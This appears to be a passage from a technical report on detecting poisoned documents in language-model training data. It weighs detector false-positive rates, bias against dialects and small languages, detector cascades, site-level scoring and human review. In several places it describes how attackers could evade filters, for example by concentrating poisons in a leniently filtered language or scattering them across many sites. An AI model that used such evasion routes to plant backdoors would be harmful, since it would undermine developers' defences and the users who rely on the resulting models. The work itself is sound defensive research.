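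The best-known case in training corpora is the blocklist of C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl. The blocklist removes pages that contain any of a set of mostly sexual and obscene words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) showed that it removes a disproportionate amount of African American English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later used a classifier to count documents in African American English, both in C4 and in a version made without the blocklist. These counts make it possible to calculate the disparity in removal.

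| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |

The labelled documents were about five times as likely to be removed as documents in general. But the 166,000 that the blocklist removed account for only 0.04 percentage points of the overall removal rate of 7.6%, so that rate would have looked the same if the blocklist had kept them all.

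The classifier's labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English check a sample. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier had scored at 50–60% probability, but in only 23% of those scored above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 37% is therefore the loss among texts the classifier labelled as African American English, and the loss of genuine African American English could be higher or lower. This is the base-rate problem again, because the dialect is so rare in these corpora.

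The labelled share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% of documents across the study's 12 corpora, except in a corpus of educational pages, where it was 0.0009%. At 0.007%, the running example would contain 70,000 labelled documents. A detector that wrongly flagged 37% of them would remove about 26,000, but this would add only 26 per million to its overall false-positive rate.

Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but most have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents that their classifier had labelled as African American English with at least 80% probability, and on an equal number in mainstream white American English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters trained on Wikipedia and other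 sources. The comparison shows the direction of the bias but not how many documents each filter would remove, because that depends on the threshold. The African American English documents were also shorter on average, which may have affected some scores.

Filter scores vary with the kind of text as well as the dialect. Most of the filters scored transcripts of African American speech higher than song lyrics and social media posts. A single rate for the dialect would hide those differences, just as the overall rate hides differences between dialects.

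Filters can also treat documents differently depending on whom they describe. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They matched names in the pages to a database of 10.8 million people, found about 128,000 mentions per sample, and counted how many each filter removed. They grouped people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table shows results for three of the filters.

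| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list of the kind used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed more mentions of women, while both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. The other four filters, a second word list and three toxicity classifiers, also affected a group of women most, but each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. The first list's most frequent matches were sexual words, and the occupation that it and similar filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the difference follows from the filters' purpose. That reason would not justify a similar difference in a poison detector,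 because a legitimate document is a false positive whatever its subject.

### Technical text and unusual formatting

Technical documents can look suspicious because of their form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three public corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. Poison Fountain's faulty text mostly resembles technical documentation, so the researchers compared it with 2,000 real documents of similar length from seven open-source software projects. They also ran documents already in FineWeb through the pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed the filters.

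| | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The FineWeb pipeline removed nearly all the real documentation and a smaller share of the faulty text. Most of the faulty text that the pipelines removed broke one rule, which requires most of a document's words to contain a letter. Real documentation broke this rule even more often, probably because it is full of numbers, symbols and code fragments.

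These pipelines show how a poison detector could look useful when it isn't, though they aren't poison detectors themselves. The FineWeb pipeline removed 87.0% of the faulty text and 15.2% of the documents already in FineWeb. If those were the only legitimate documents in the test, removal would have a likelihood ratio of 5.7. But the pipeline also removed 99.7% of real documentation. For that comparison the ratio is 0.87, so removal makes it slightly less likely that a document is faulty. The 5.7 is also inflated because documents in FineWeb had already passed a version of the same filters.

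Even when a detector produces few false positives, they can follow a pattern. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool for finding instructions to language models hidden in a document, for example in white letters on a white page. The tool first looks for passages that resemble such instructions. It then compares the text stored in the file with what character-recognition software reads from an image of the page, and flags suspicious words that are missing from the image.

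Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly. In two, the software had misread letters that don't occur in English, and the third had a long passage in very small print. Murray had also collected 113 real documents that contained hidden instructions, and the tool found the instructions in all of them.

Three false positives in 3,257 papers is a rate of 0.092%, which would produce about 920,000 false positives in the running example. With only three errors to estimate from, the true rate for such papers could be as high as 0.24% at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher still in a web corpus, because English conference papers contain few of the letters that caused two of the three errors.

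### A separate threshold for each group

The developer can equalise the losses by giving each group its own threshold, for example at the 99th percentile of its legitimate documents' scores. The 20,000-document language then loses about 200 documents instead of 6,000, and the overall false-positive rate hardly changes.

Developers already adapt quality filters in this way. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline that requires lines to end in punctuation in languages with Latin script but drops the requirement for Arabic, because informal Arabic web text often lacks end punctuation. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare several ways of adapting English filtering rules to nine other languages. For two of the three sets of rules, the best method removed a fixed share of reference text in every language, either 10% or the share that the original rule removed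 in English. For the third set, placing each threshold the same number of standard deviations from the language's average worked better, though this doesn't equalise the losses.

Those experiments measured how well the models performed, so they can't show how many poisons a separate threshold would miss. We can roughly estimate this with the bell-curve detector from earlier, which has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If it flags 30% of legitimate documents in the small language, those documents must score about 1.8 standard deviations higher on average than other legitimate documents. The effect of a separate threshold on recall depends on whether poisons in that language also score higher.

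| | Common threshold | Language's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate documents flagged, out of 20,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Recall if poisons in the language score the same as elsewhere | 99% | 70% |
| Recall if they also score 1.8 standard deviations higher | over 99.9% | 99% |

If the language raises all scores equally, the separate threshold only corrects a bias and lowers recall by almost nothing. If it raises only the scores of legitimate documents, recall in that language falls by 29 percentage points. A developer has to test this with known poisons in the language, because the scores of legitimate documents can't distinguish the two cases. Tests on English dialects suggest that the answer varies. One of the filters that Kim and colleagues tested, OpenAI's moderation service, caught 30.0% of unsafe requests in standard English but 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

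Retraining the detector may avoid the trade-off. Kim and colleagues retrained the filter that had flagged so much Chicano English, using equal numbers of examples from all six varieties without increasing the total. This removed the bias. They also got most of the benefit by keeping an unbalanced training set and showing the filter examples from the rarer varieties more often. But they had harmful and harmless examples in every variety, whereas a developer would first need example poisons in each language.

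### How many documents each group needs

The accuracy of a separate threshold depends on the size of the sample used to set it. If none of 300 legitimate documents from a group is flagged, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the group's false-positive rate is below 1%. Setting a threshold for a 1% rate, with 95% confidence that the true rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, takes a sample of about 9,600 legitimate documents, of which about 96 would score above the threshold.

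Few languages have that many documents. In FineWeb2, only 203 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script have at least 10,000 documents. Another 642 have 100 or fewer, so at most one document in each would lie above a 1% threshold.

The available documents may also be unrepresentative. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A threshold based on scripture and encyclopedia articles could still flag far too many forum posts. Some documents are also in the wrong language. Before a final cleaning step, over 10% of the documents in about a third of the languages' corpora contained none of the language's distinctive words. For some languages with a widely used relative, text in the wrong language made up more than 90% of the corpus.

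A developer can combine related languages until the group is large enough to measure its false-positive rate, although the smallest languages may still lose a disproportionate share of their documents. The target rate can also be looser for a single language than for the whole corpus. A false-positive rate of 0.1% in the language with 20,000 documents wrongly flags 20 of them and adds only 0.02 per million to the overall rate. Testing about 3,000 legitimate documents without a false alarm is enough to confirm a rate that low.

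Another possibility is to leave the smallest groups unfiltered. The 1,394 combinations with 1,000 documents or fewer together contain at most 1.4 million documents, less than 0.03% of FineWeb2. Exempting them would keep every legitimate document the detector would have flagged there, but it would also keep every poisoned document.

### Whether lenient groups attract attackers

An attacker who learns that a filter is lenient towards one language could concentrate poisons there. Suppose poisons in the small language score the same as those in other languages, and an attack needs 100 of them to pass the filter. On average, the attacker has to plant about 10,000 under the common threshold, but only about 330 if the language has its own threshold. Other safeguards may also be weaker in such languages. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that common data-quality checks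 missed most poisons, even crude ones, in language pairs with little training data.

But poisons aren't rare in a small group if an attacker puts them all there. Suppose the language has 250 poisons alongside its 20,000 legitimate documents, a prevalence of about 1.2%. The detector flags about 200 legitimate documents and 175 poisons at the language's own threshold, so its precision there is about 47%, compared with about 4% at the common threshold.

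The attack would also noticeably raise the number of flags in the small language, where 175 extra flags would nearly double the expected 200, which would normally vary by only about 14 either way. The same increase would be too small to notice among the 10 million flags in the whole corpus. The comparison is less exact because the language's false-positive rate is uncertain, but an increase that large should still stand out if the developer has calibrated the threshold on a few thousand documents.

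This check works only if the developer sets the threshold on separate text that the attacker is unlikely to have poisoned, such as older crawls. If the developer instead flags the highest-scoring 1% of current documents in each language, every language will have a 1% flag rate, whether or not someone has attacked it.

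## Combine several tests to lower the false-positive rate

No detector described so far has a measured false-positive rate near one in a million on web text. Several weaker tests combined can reach that rate if they rarely flag the same clean documents. A developer can also score groups of documents instead of single ones, so that weak evidence adds up.

### Pass the flags of a cheap test to a costlier one

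A cascade is a series of tests in which each test after the first runs only on the documents that the previous one flagged. The cascade flags a document only if every test does. The first test must use little compute per document because it runs on the whole corpus. It also needs high recall, because later tests can't catch the poisoned documents it misses.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the recalls of two tests, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. Suppose their errors are independent: among poisons, and also among legitimate documents, the first test's verdict says nothing about the second's. The rates then multiply:

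combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The table applies this to the running example, with tests that each have 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Number of tests | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisons flagged | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 10 million | 0.0095% |
| 2 | about 90% | 0.01% | about 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
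| 3 | about 86% | 1 in a million | about 860 | 1,000 | 46% |

Likelihood ratios multiply too. Each of the three tests has a ratio of 95, so their combined ratio is 95 × 95 × 95, or about 857,000. That is close to the million needed for a flagged document to have an even chance of being poisoned at 1 ppm.

The later tests can be expensive because they examine fewer documents. The second examines about 10 million, or 1% of the corpus, and the third about 100,000. Even if the second test costs 100 times as much per document as the first, adding it only doubles the total cost.

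The cascade raises precision but lowers recall. Three tests together miss about 143 of the 1,000 poisons. Defending against a single backdoor that works with 100 poisons requires 92% recall, so each of the three tests would need a recall of about 97%.

### When the tests make the same mistakes

If the errors are not independent, the combined false-positive rate is the first test's rate multiplied by the share of its false positives that the second test also flags, not by the second test's ordinary false-positive rate. If that share is half, the combined rate is 1% × 0.5, or 0.5%. In the running example, the cascade then flags 5 million legitimate documents, and its precision is about 0.018%, compared with 0.9% if the errors were independent.

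Dependence between the tests affects recall much less than it affects the false-positive rate. If two tests each miss 5% of the poisoned documents, requiring both to flag a document misses between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Their combined false-positive rate can be anywhere from zero to 1%.

The tests' false positives are likely to overlap because many tests react to the same oddities, such as rare words, unusual spelling or a page full of symbols. Suppose each test has a 1% false-positive rate, and 1% of legitimate documents are technical manuals. If each test wrongly flags half of the manuals, it must also flag about 0.5% of the other legitimate documents. Even if the tests err independently within each kind of document, both will flag the same quarter of the manuals, so the combined rate is about 0.25%, rather than the 0.01% expected if their errors were fully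 independent. Adding a third test like these would only halve the combined rate.

The manuals account for half of the first test's false positives and 99% of those that remain after the second test. Running tests in sequence can therefore reduce the total number of false positives while concentrating the remaining ones in one kind of writing.

*TraceGuard* uses agreement between five rankings because a harmless but unusual example may stand out in one of them. But the rankings all draw on the same six measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five unrelated tests.

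A developer can measure how much two tests' false positives overlap by running the second test on legitimate documents that the first wrongly flagged. If the first test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the second can flag at most one in 10,000 of these documents to keep the combined rate at one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming this requires running the second test on 30,000 of the first test's false positives without it flagging any. Collecting that many takes about 3 million legitimate documents, as many as for a single detector, but the more resource-intensive second test has to run only 30,000 times.

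Tests that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* describes a two-stage method of this sort for fine-tuning data, where each example pairs an input with a response. First, a small reference model answers the same input, and the method flags the example if the two responses differ sharply. The method then clusters the flagged responses by their wording. Poisoned responses that teach a model the same output fall into tight clusters, while badly translated but harmless sentences have little in common.

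On two translation datasets, this cascade caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the poisons, with a reported false-positive rate of 0.0%. But poisons made up 1% to 5% of the examples, and a rate that rounds to 0.0% could still mean up to 500,000 false positives in the running example. The first stage is needed partly because rare poisons are hard to tell apart by clustering alone, and that stage has no direct equivalent in pretraining, where most documents are not answers to anything.

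### A working cascade for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* shows that a cascade can run on hundreds of millions of documents with little compute. Its cascade looked for text about dual-use biology, so the results don't directly show how well a cascade detects poisoned documents.

The first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately. This cleared 91.58% of about 410 million pretraining documents and left about 35 million for the second stage, ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had trained to recognise the target material. The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* gives a simplified example. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus passes the blocklist, while a reminder to cover your cough goes to ModernBERT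 because it mentions pathogens, and ModernBERT clears it.

The whole process used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. About two thirds of that went to preparing the classifier's training examples with a larger model. Running the classifier on the documents took about 0.25% of the computing power used to train the model.

The paper gives precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier. On a test set in which about 36% of documents were on target, the blocklist had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 69%, yet the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of the real corpus. The test set was much harder than the corpus because its harmless documents included many biology papers, as well as web pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

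The share of documents removed depended on the classifier's threshold. At 0.5, the two stages removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or nearly 4 million. The team also filtered a smaller, higher-quality collection for the last part of training. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published with the models, gives the models' scores on four general tests and on multiple-choice questions about the target subjects. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

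| Filter | Share removed from the final collection | Score on target subjects | Average general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Both stages, threshold 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist only | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |

The most selective filter left the model with more of the unwanted knowledge. At the lower threshold, the cascade did almost as well as the blocklist alone while removing about half as many documents from the final collection. The general scores don't consistently rise or fall with the amount removed. Each row represents only one model, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

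The team did not measure either stage's accuracy on the real corpus, but it read some of the documents that both stages flagged at the lower threshold. Many were probably false positives, including an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. The blocklist and the classifier were both built using scientific papers about infectious disease, and pandemic vocabulary triggered both. The very low threshold also made such errors more likely.

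### A second test that made filtering worse

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work was done at Anthropic, and the six methods were:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what to flag;
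- two methods that flag a document if a model specialised in harmful text finds it much more predictable than an ordinary model does, one specialised by fine-tuning and the other by examples in its prompt;
- a simple classifier based on words and word pairs;
- a search for the names of dangerous items.

The instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model with 0.94. The name search had no F1 score because it covered only some of the harms. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model and tried two ways of adding a second test to it.

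One filter was a cascade in which the instructed model checked the documents that the small model had flagged. The instructed model had the best score of the six, but the cascade failed. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about the dangerous subjects than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed from the model-written test documents, and that a short set of instructions may not capture what counts as harmful. In a cascade, the second test can only clear documents that the first one flagged, so a poor second test loses harmful documents that the first one caught.

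The other variant flagged a document if either the small model or the name search did. Unlike a cascade, this rule raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Two independent tests, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would together have 99.75% recall and a 1.99% false-positive rate. In the experiment, the rule brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing those names.

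The researchers therefore used the small model alone. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the trained model's accuracy on the dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

### Why these results don't carry over to 1 ppm

On a balanced test set, an F1 of 0.94 with equal precision and recall means a false-positive rate of 6%. At a prevalence of 1 ppm, about one flag in 64,000 would then be correct. The false-positive rate is probably lower on ordinary web pages, because the harmless test documents were all answers to chemistry and biology questions. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text from the real corpus and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove.

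But precision that good depends on how common the target is. If 90% of the flags were right and the target made up 0.1% of the corpus (1,000 ppm), the filter's likelihood ratio would be about 9,000, far better than that of any poison detector discussed here. At 1 ppm, the same filter would have a precision of about 0.9%.

The prevalence of dangerous biology in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus is also unknown, but it was at least 940 ppm if just a tenth of the documents removed at the 0.5 threshold contained such material. A filter that removed the same share of the running example's corpus, 0.94%, would discard 9.4 million documents to catch at most 1,000 poisoned ones, so its precision could not exceed about 0.011%.

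Both teams also had a target that was easier to describe. Texts about a scientific subject share its vocabulary, the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise them, and thousands of labelled examples already existed for biology. Removing only some of the texts on a subject can still reduce a model's knowledge of it, but a backdoor may survive if only some of the poisoned documents are removed.

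### Score groups of documents

An attack needs many documents that teach the model the same thing, so the poisoned documents often have something in common, such as a phrase, a template or the website they come from. *TraceGuard* builds on this idea, because even if an attacker makes each example look normal, the examples must still push the model in the same direction.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses an existing clustering method, CUBE, to look for small, compact groups of similar examples. It then treats words and phrases that are unusually common in those groups as possible triggers. It evaluates the repaired models but does not measure how many of the grouped examples were poisoned.

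Suppose the running example's billion documents come from 10 million websites with 100 pages each, and the 1,000 poisons fill ten of those sites. The developer has only a weak detector, with 30% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

1. Judging one page at a time, the detector flags 300 poisons and about 10 million legitimate pages. Its precision is 0.003%.
2. On average, it flags one page of a legitimate site and 30 pages of a poisoned one.
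3. The developer therefore flags a whole site if the detector flags at least ten of its pages. If errors on different pages are independent, a legitimate site has about a 1 in 13 million chance of reaching ten, while a poisoned site is almost certain to.
4. Among 10 million sites, this rule flags all ten poisoned ones and, on average, 0.8 legitimate ones. About 93% of the flagged sites are poisoned.

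Deleting those sites would remove all 1,000 poisoned pages and, on average, fewer than 100 legitimate ones. One site in a million is poisoned, the same prevalence as before. The improvement comes from combining 100 weak verdicts into a strong one. Testing sites instead of pages also leaves only a hundredth as many units that could cause a false alarm.

### When groups hide poisons or condemn a whole site

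Pages on one site often share a template, so a detector's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one legitimate site in 1,000, or 10,000 sites in total, has a template that makes the detector flag half its pages. These sites add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but they all exceed the limit of ten flagged pages. The developer would then flag 10,000 legitimate sites along with ten poisoned ones, so precision would be 0.1%.

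That puts a million legitimate pages at risk, compared with 10 million when the detector judges pages individually, but each affected site could disappear completely, along with any information found only there. Checking a few pages from each of about 10,000 sites is at least feasible, unlike checking 10 million separate pages.

An attacker could cause the opposite problem by scattering the poisons over many unrelated websites, as with the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. If the 1,000 poisons in the example were on 1,000 different sites, each site would have one poisoned page and 99 legitimate ones. The detector would flag about 1.3 pages on each affected site, compared with one on an unaffected site, and almost no affected site would reach ten flagged pages. Even if the developer identified such a site, deleting it would remove 99 legitimate pages along with the one poison.

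Poisons can also go unnoticed on large sites. On a site with a million pages, the detector wrongly flags about 10,000, and that number varies by about 100 by chance. A hundred poisons would add only 30 flags, well within that variation. A fixed limit of ten flagged pages would mark every site of that size as poisoned, so the developer has to compare each site's flags with the number expected for its size.

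Grouping documents by wording can connect poisoned documents on different sites. If 250 documents share an unusual phrase and the weak detector flags 75 of them, that is far more than the two or three it would flag among 250 ordinary documents. But legitimate pages also share text, such as licence notices, menus and standard forms, and a detector that flags one copy will probably flag them all. *TraceGuard* therefore looks for phrases that recur among the most suspicious examples but are not common in the whole collection. This helps avoid false positives from a notice that appears everywhere, but not from a template that only a few hundred odd-looking pages use.

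The method also misses poisons that express the same idea in different words. Clustering by meaning, as CleanBase does, might connect them, but it might also connect legitimate documents on the same topic.

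## Choose between deletion, review and milder treatment

A developer can delete a flagged document, have someone read it first, or train on it with less weight, without its suspicious passages or in a rewritten form. The choice affects how much is lost to a wrong flag and how much harm a correct one prevents, but it doesn't change the detector's precision, which stays at about one correct flag in 10,000 in the running example.

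### When a look costs less than a lost document

Deleting a flagged document gains B if it is poisoned and loses c if it is legitimate, so the average gain is PB − (1 − P)c, where P is the probability that a flagged document is poisoned. Reviewing a flagged document takes effort worth v, whether or not it is poisoned. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the average gain from review is PB − v.

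At low precision, 1 − P is almost exactly 1, so review is better than deletion only if v is less than c.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumes a wage of $20 an hour in its estimate of the cost of moderating Twitter. At that wage, spending one minute reviewing a document costs 33 cents. At that cost, review is better than deletion only if the wrongly flagged documents are worth more than 33 cents each on average. If every document in the running example were worth that much, the corpus would be worth $333 million. Many web pages are probably worth less to a developer, but one of the last few hundred pages in a small language may be worth far more. The developer could review only the flagged documents in such groups and delete the other flagged documents.

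The total amount of work depends mainly on the false-positive rate. The table assumes 99% recall and one minute per flag.

| False-positive rate | Documents to review | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost per flagged poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 167,000 | $3.3 million | $3,400 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 16,700 | $334,000 | $337 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101,000 | 1,680 | $33,700 | $34 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 183 | $3,700 | $3.70 |
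| 1 in a million | 1,990 | 33 | $660 | $0.67 |

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to complete 167,000 hours of review. If the false-positive rate were one in 100,000, the same person would finish in about five weeks.

A minute per document is also optimistic, because a document of 1,000 tokens has roughly 750 words and takes about three minutes to read carefully. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets, which they call the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research. Reviewing 10 million flagged documents once would take about six times as many judgements, on much longer texts.

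### Hold flagged documents out, or train on them meanwhile

If the reviewers can't finish before training starts, the developer has to decide what to do with the unread documents. Suppose the reviewers check a random tenth of the 10 million flagged documents and make no mistakes.

- If flagged documents stay out of the training data until someone clears them, 9 million legitimate documents miss the training run. Only the ten poisons that the detector missed get in.
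- If flagged documents stay in until someone rejects them, no legitimate documents are lost. But the reviewers have found only 99 of the 990 flagged poisons, so 901 survive, including the ten that the detector missed.

Holding flagged documents out of training has the same effect as deleting them, unless a reviewer clears them in time. The loss may be temporary, because a document cleared too late for one model can still go into the next model's training data. Training on flagged documents before they are reviewed is riskier, because rejecting a document after the run doesn't undo what the model has learned from it. The developer would have to retrain or repair the model.

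The choice also affects which documents to read first. If flagged documents are held out, reviewers help most by restoring valuable legitimate ones, so they should start with small groups and with documents that scored just above the threshold. If flagged documents stay in, reviewers should start with the highest scores, where poisons are most likely.

### Read only the highest-scored flags

A developer who trains on flagged documents that nobody has reviewed can set a review budget and read down from the top of the list. The next table shows how many poisoned documents this would find with the bell-curve detector from earlier sections, assuming that reviewers recognise every one they see.

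| Hours of review | Documents read | Share of the 1,000 poisons found | Legitimate documents read per poison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 35% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 60% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 79% | 75 |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 92% | 650 |
| 167,000 | 10 million | 99% | 10,100 |

Reviewers find 789 poisons in the first 1,000 hours and only about 200 more in the next 166,000. Whether 1,000 hours are enough depends on the attack. Reaching the 70% recall that stops four backdoors with 250 poisons each takes about 320 hours, while reaching the 92% that stops a single backdoor with all 1,000 poisons takes 10,000 hours.

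Hate speech moderation suggests that real detectors rank less well than this. Tonneau and colleagues started from all 375 million public tweets of one day in 2022 and had a representative sample labelled by trained native speakers. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No classifier could identify them with both high precision and high recall, but the best ones put about half of them in the top 3.2% of scores. A reviewer reading that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22.

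If a poison detector ranked documents equally well, half of the 1,000 poisoned documents would be among the 32 million with the highest scores. Reviewing those 32 million at one minute each would take 533,000 hours. The highest-scored items can also include many lookalikes. When tweets were ranked for hate speech, an average of 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but weren't hate speech, because they did not attack a protected group.

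Tonneau and colleagues still conclude that this kind of review is affordable. In their simulation, preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate speech cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. But hate speech was 2,900 times as common as poison is in the running example, and the simulated moderators could start with the tweets getting the most engagement. A developer has no comparable sign of which poison will do the most harm.

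### People miss what they rarely see

Human review is a second test with its own errors. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied much rarer targets with data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even 0.15% is 15 times the share of poisons among the 1% detector's flags.

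Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans without the routine cases mixed in, so half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening than in this later reading.

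The experiment closest to reading documents is an email task in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock describe a paradox in which automatic filters make attacks rarer, and people then become worse at catching those that remain.

Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. As a result, they missed more targets and typically raised fewer false alarms. The true shift may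 be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people in some classification tasks have instead counted more items as targets as real ones became rarer. Reviewers of flagged documents would seldom get feedback because nobody knows which ones are poisoned, so it is hard to predict how many poisons they would miss.

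These misses are especially harmful when the developer holds flagged documents out for review, because a reviewer who clears a poison puts it back into the training data. If reviewers recognised 92% of the 990 flagged poisons, they would release 79, and 89 would survive in total. If they recognised 27%, about 730 would survive, compared with ten if the developer deleted every flagged document. These rates come from a game with pictures and may not apply to text, but they show that careless review can be much worse than deleting flagged documents without review.

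A more precise detector therefore gives reviewers fewer documents to read, and it should make each poison harder to miss because poisons are a larger share of those documents. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, that share is about 9%.

### Ways to make reviewers miss less

The common safeguard of taking a majority vote among several people can fail when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more.

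The reason is that a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each reviewer recognises a target with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer catches a poisoned document with probability 0.489 and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three catches it with probability 0.484, slightly worse than one reviewer. A developer could instead reject a document if any of the three objects. Under the same assumption, this would miss only about 13% of the poisoned documents, but it would also reject more legitimate ones. The reviewers' errors probably aren't independent, because all three see the same mostly harmless material.

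Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels, and either 20% or 50% of the practice images, for which participants learned the right answer. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed them, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. With probabilities, the platform could also correct a general tendency to guess too low.

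Another remedy is to mix known targets into the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays containing a T to every 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback only on the added displays. False alarms stayed rare. But when the students had to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.

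A developer could do the same with known poisons, as long as they never enter the training data. Adding them at the same rate to the 11,000 flags in the table's fourth row would take about 37 more hours. The developer could also measure what share of the planted poisons reviewers miss under working conditions. But Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would mainly get better at spotting the kinds of poison the developer already knows. Planting targets is also not clearly better than having two people check everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over double screening, while Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading itself.

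### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read flagged documents much more cheaply than people can. Prices vary widely, but at $1 per million tokens, reading 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each costs $10,000, compared with $3.3 million for people. At $10 per million tokens, it costs $100,000. At the lower price, the model could read every document in the running example for $1 million. If the model judges each document separately, a long run of clean documents also can't make it more likely to miss a poisoned one.

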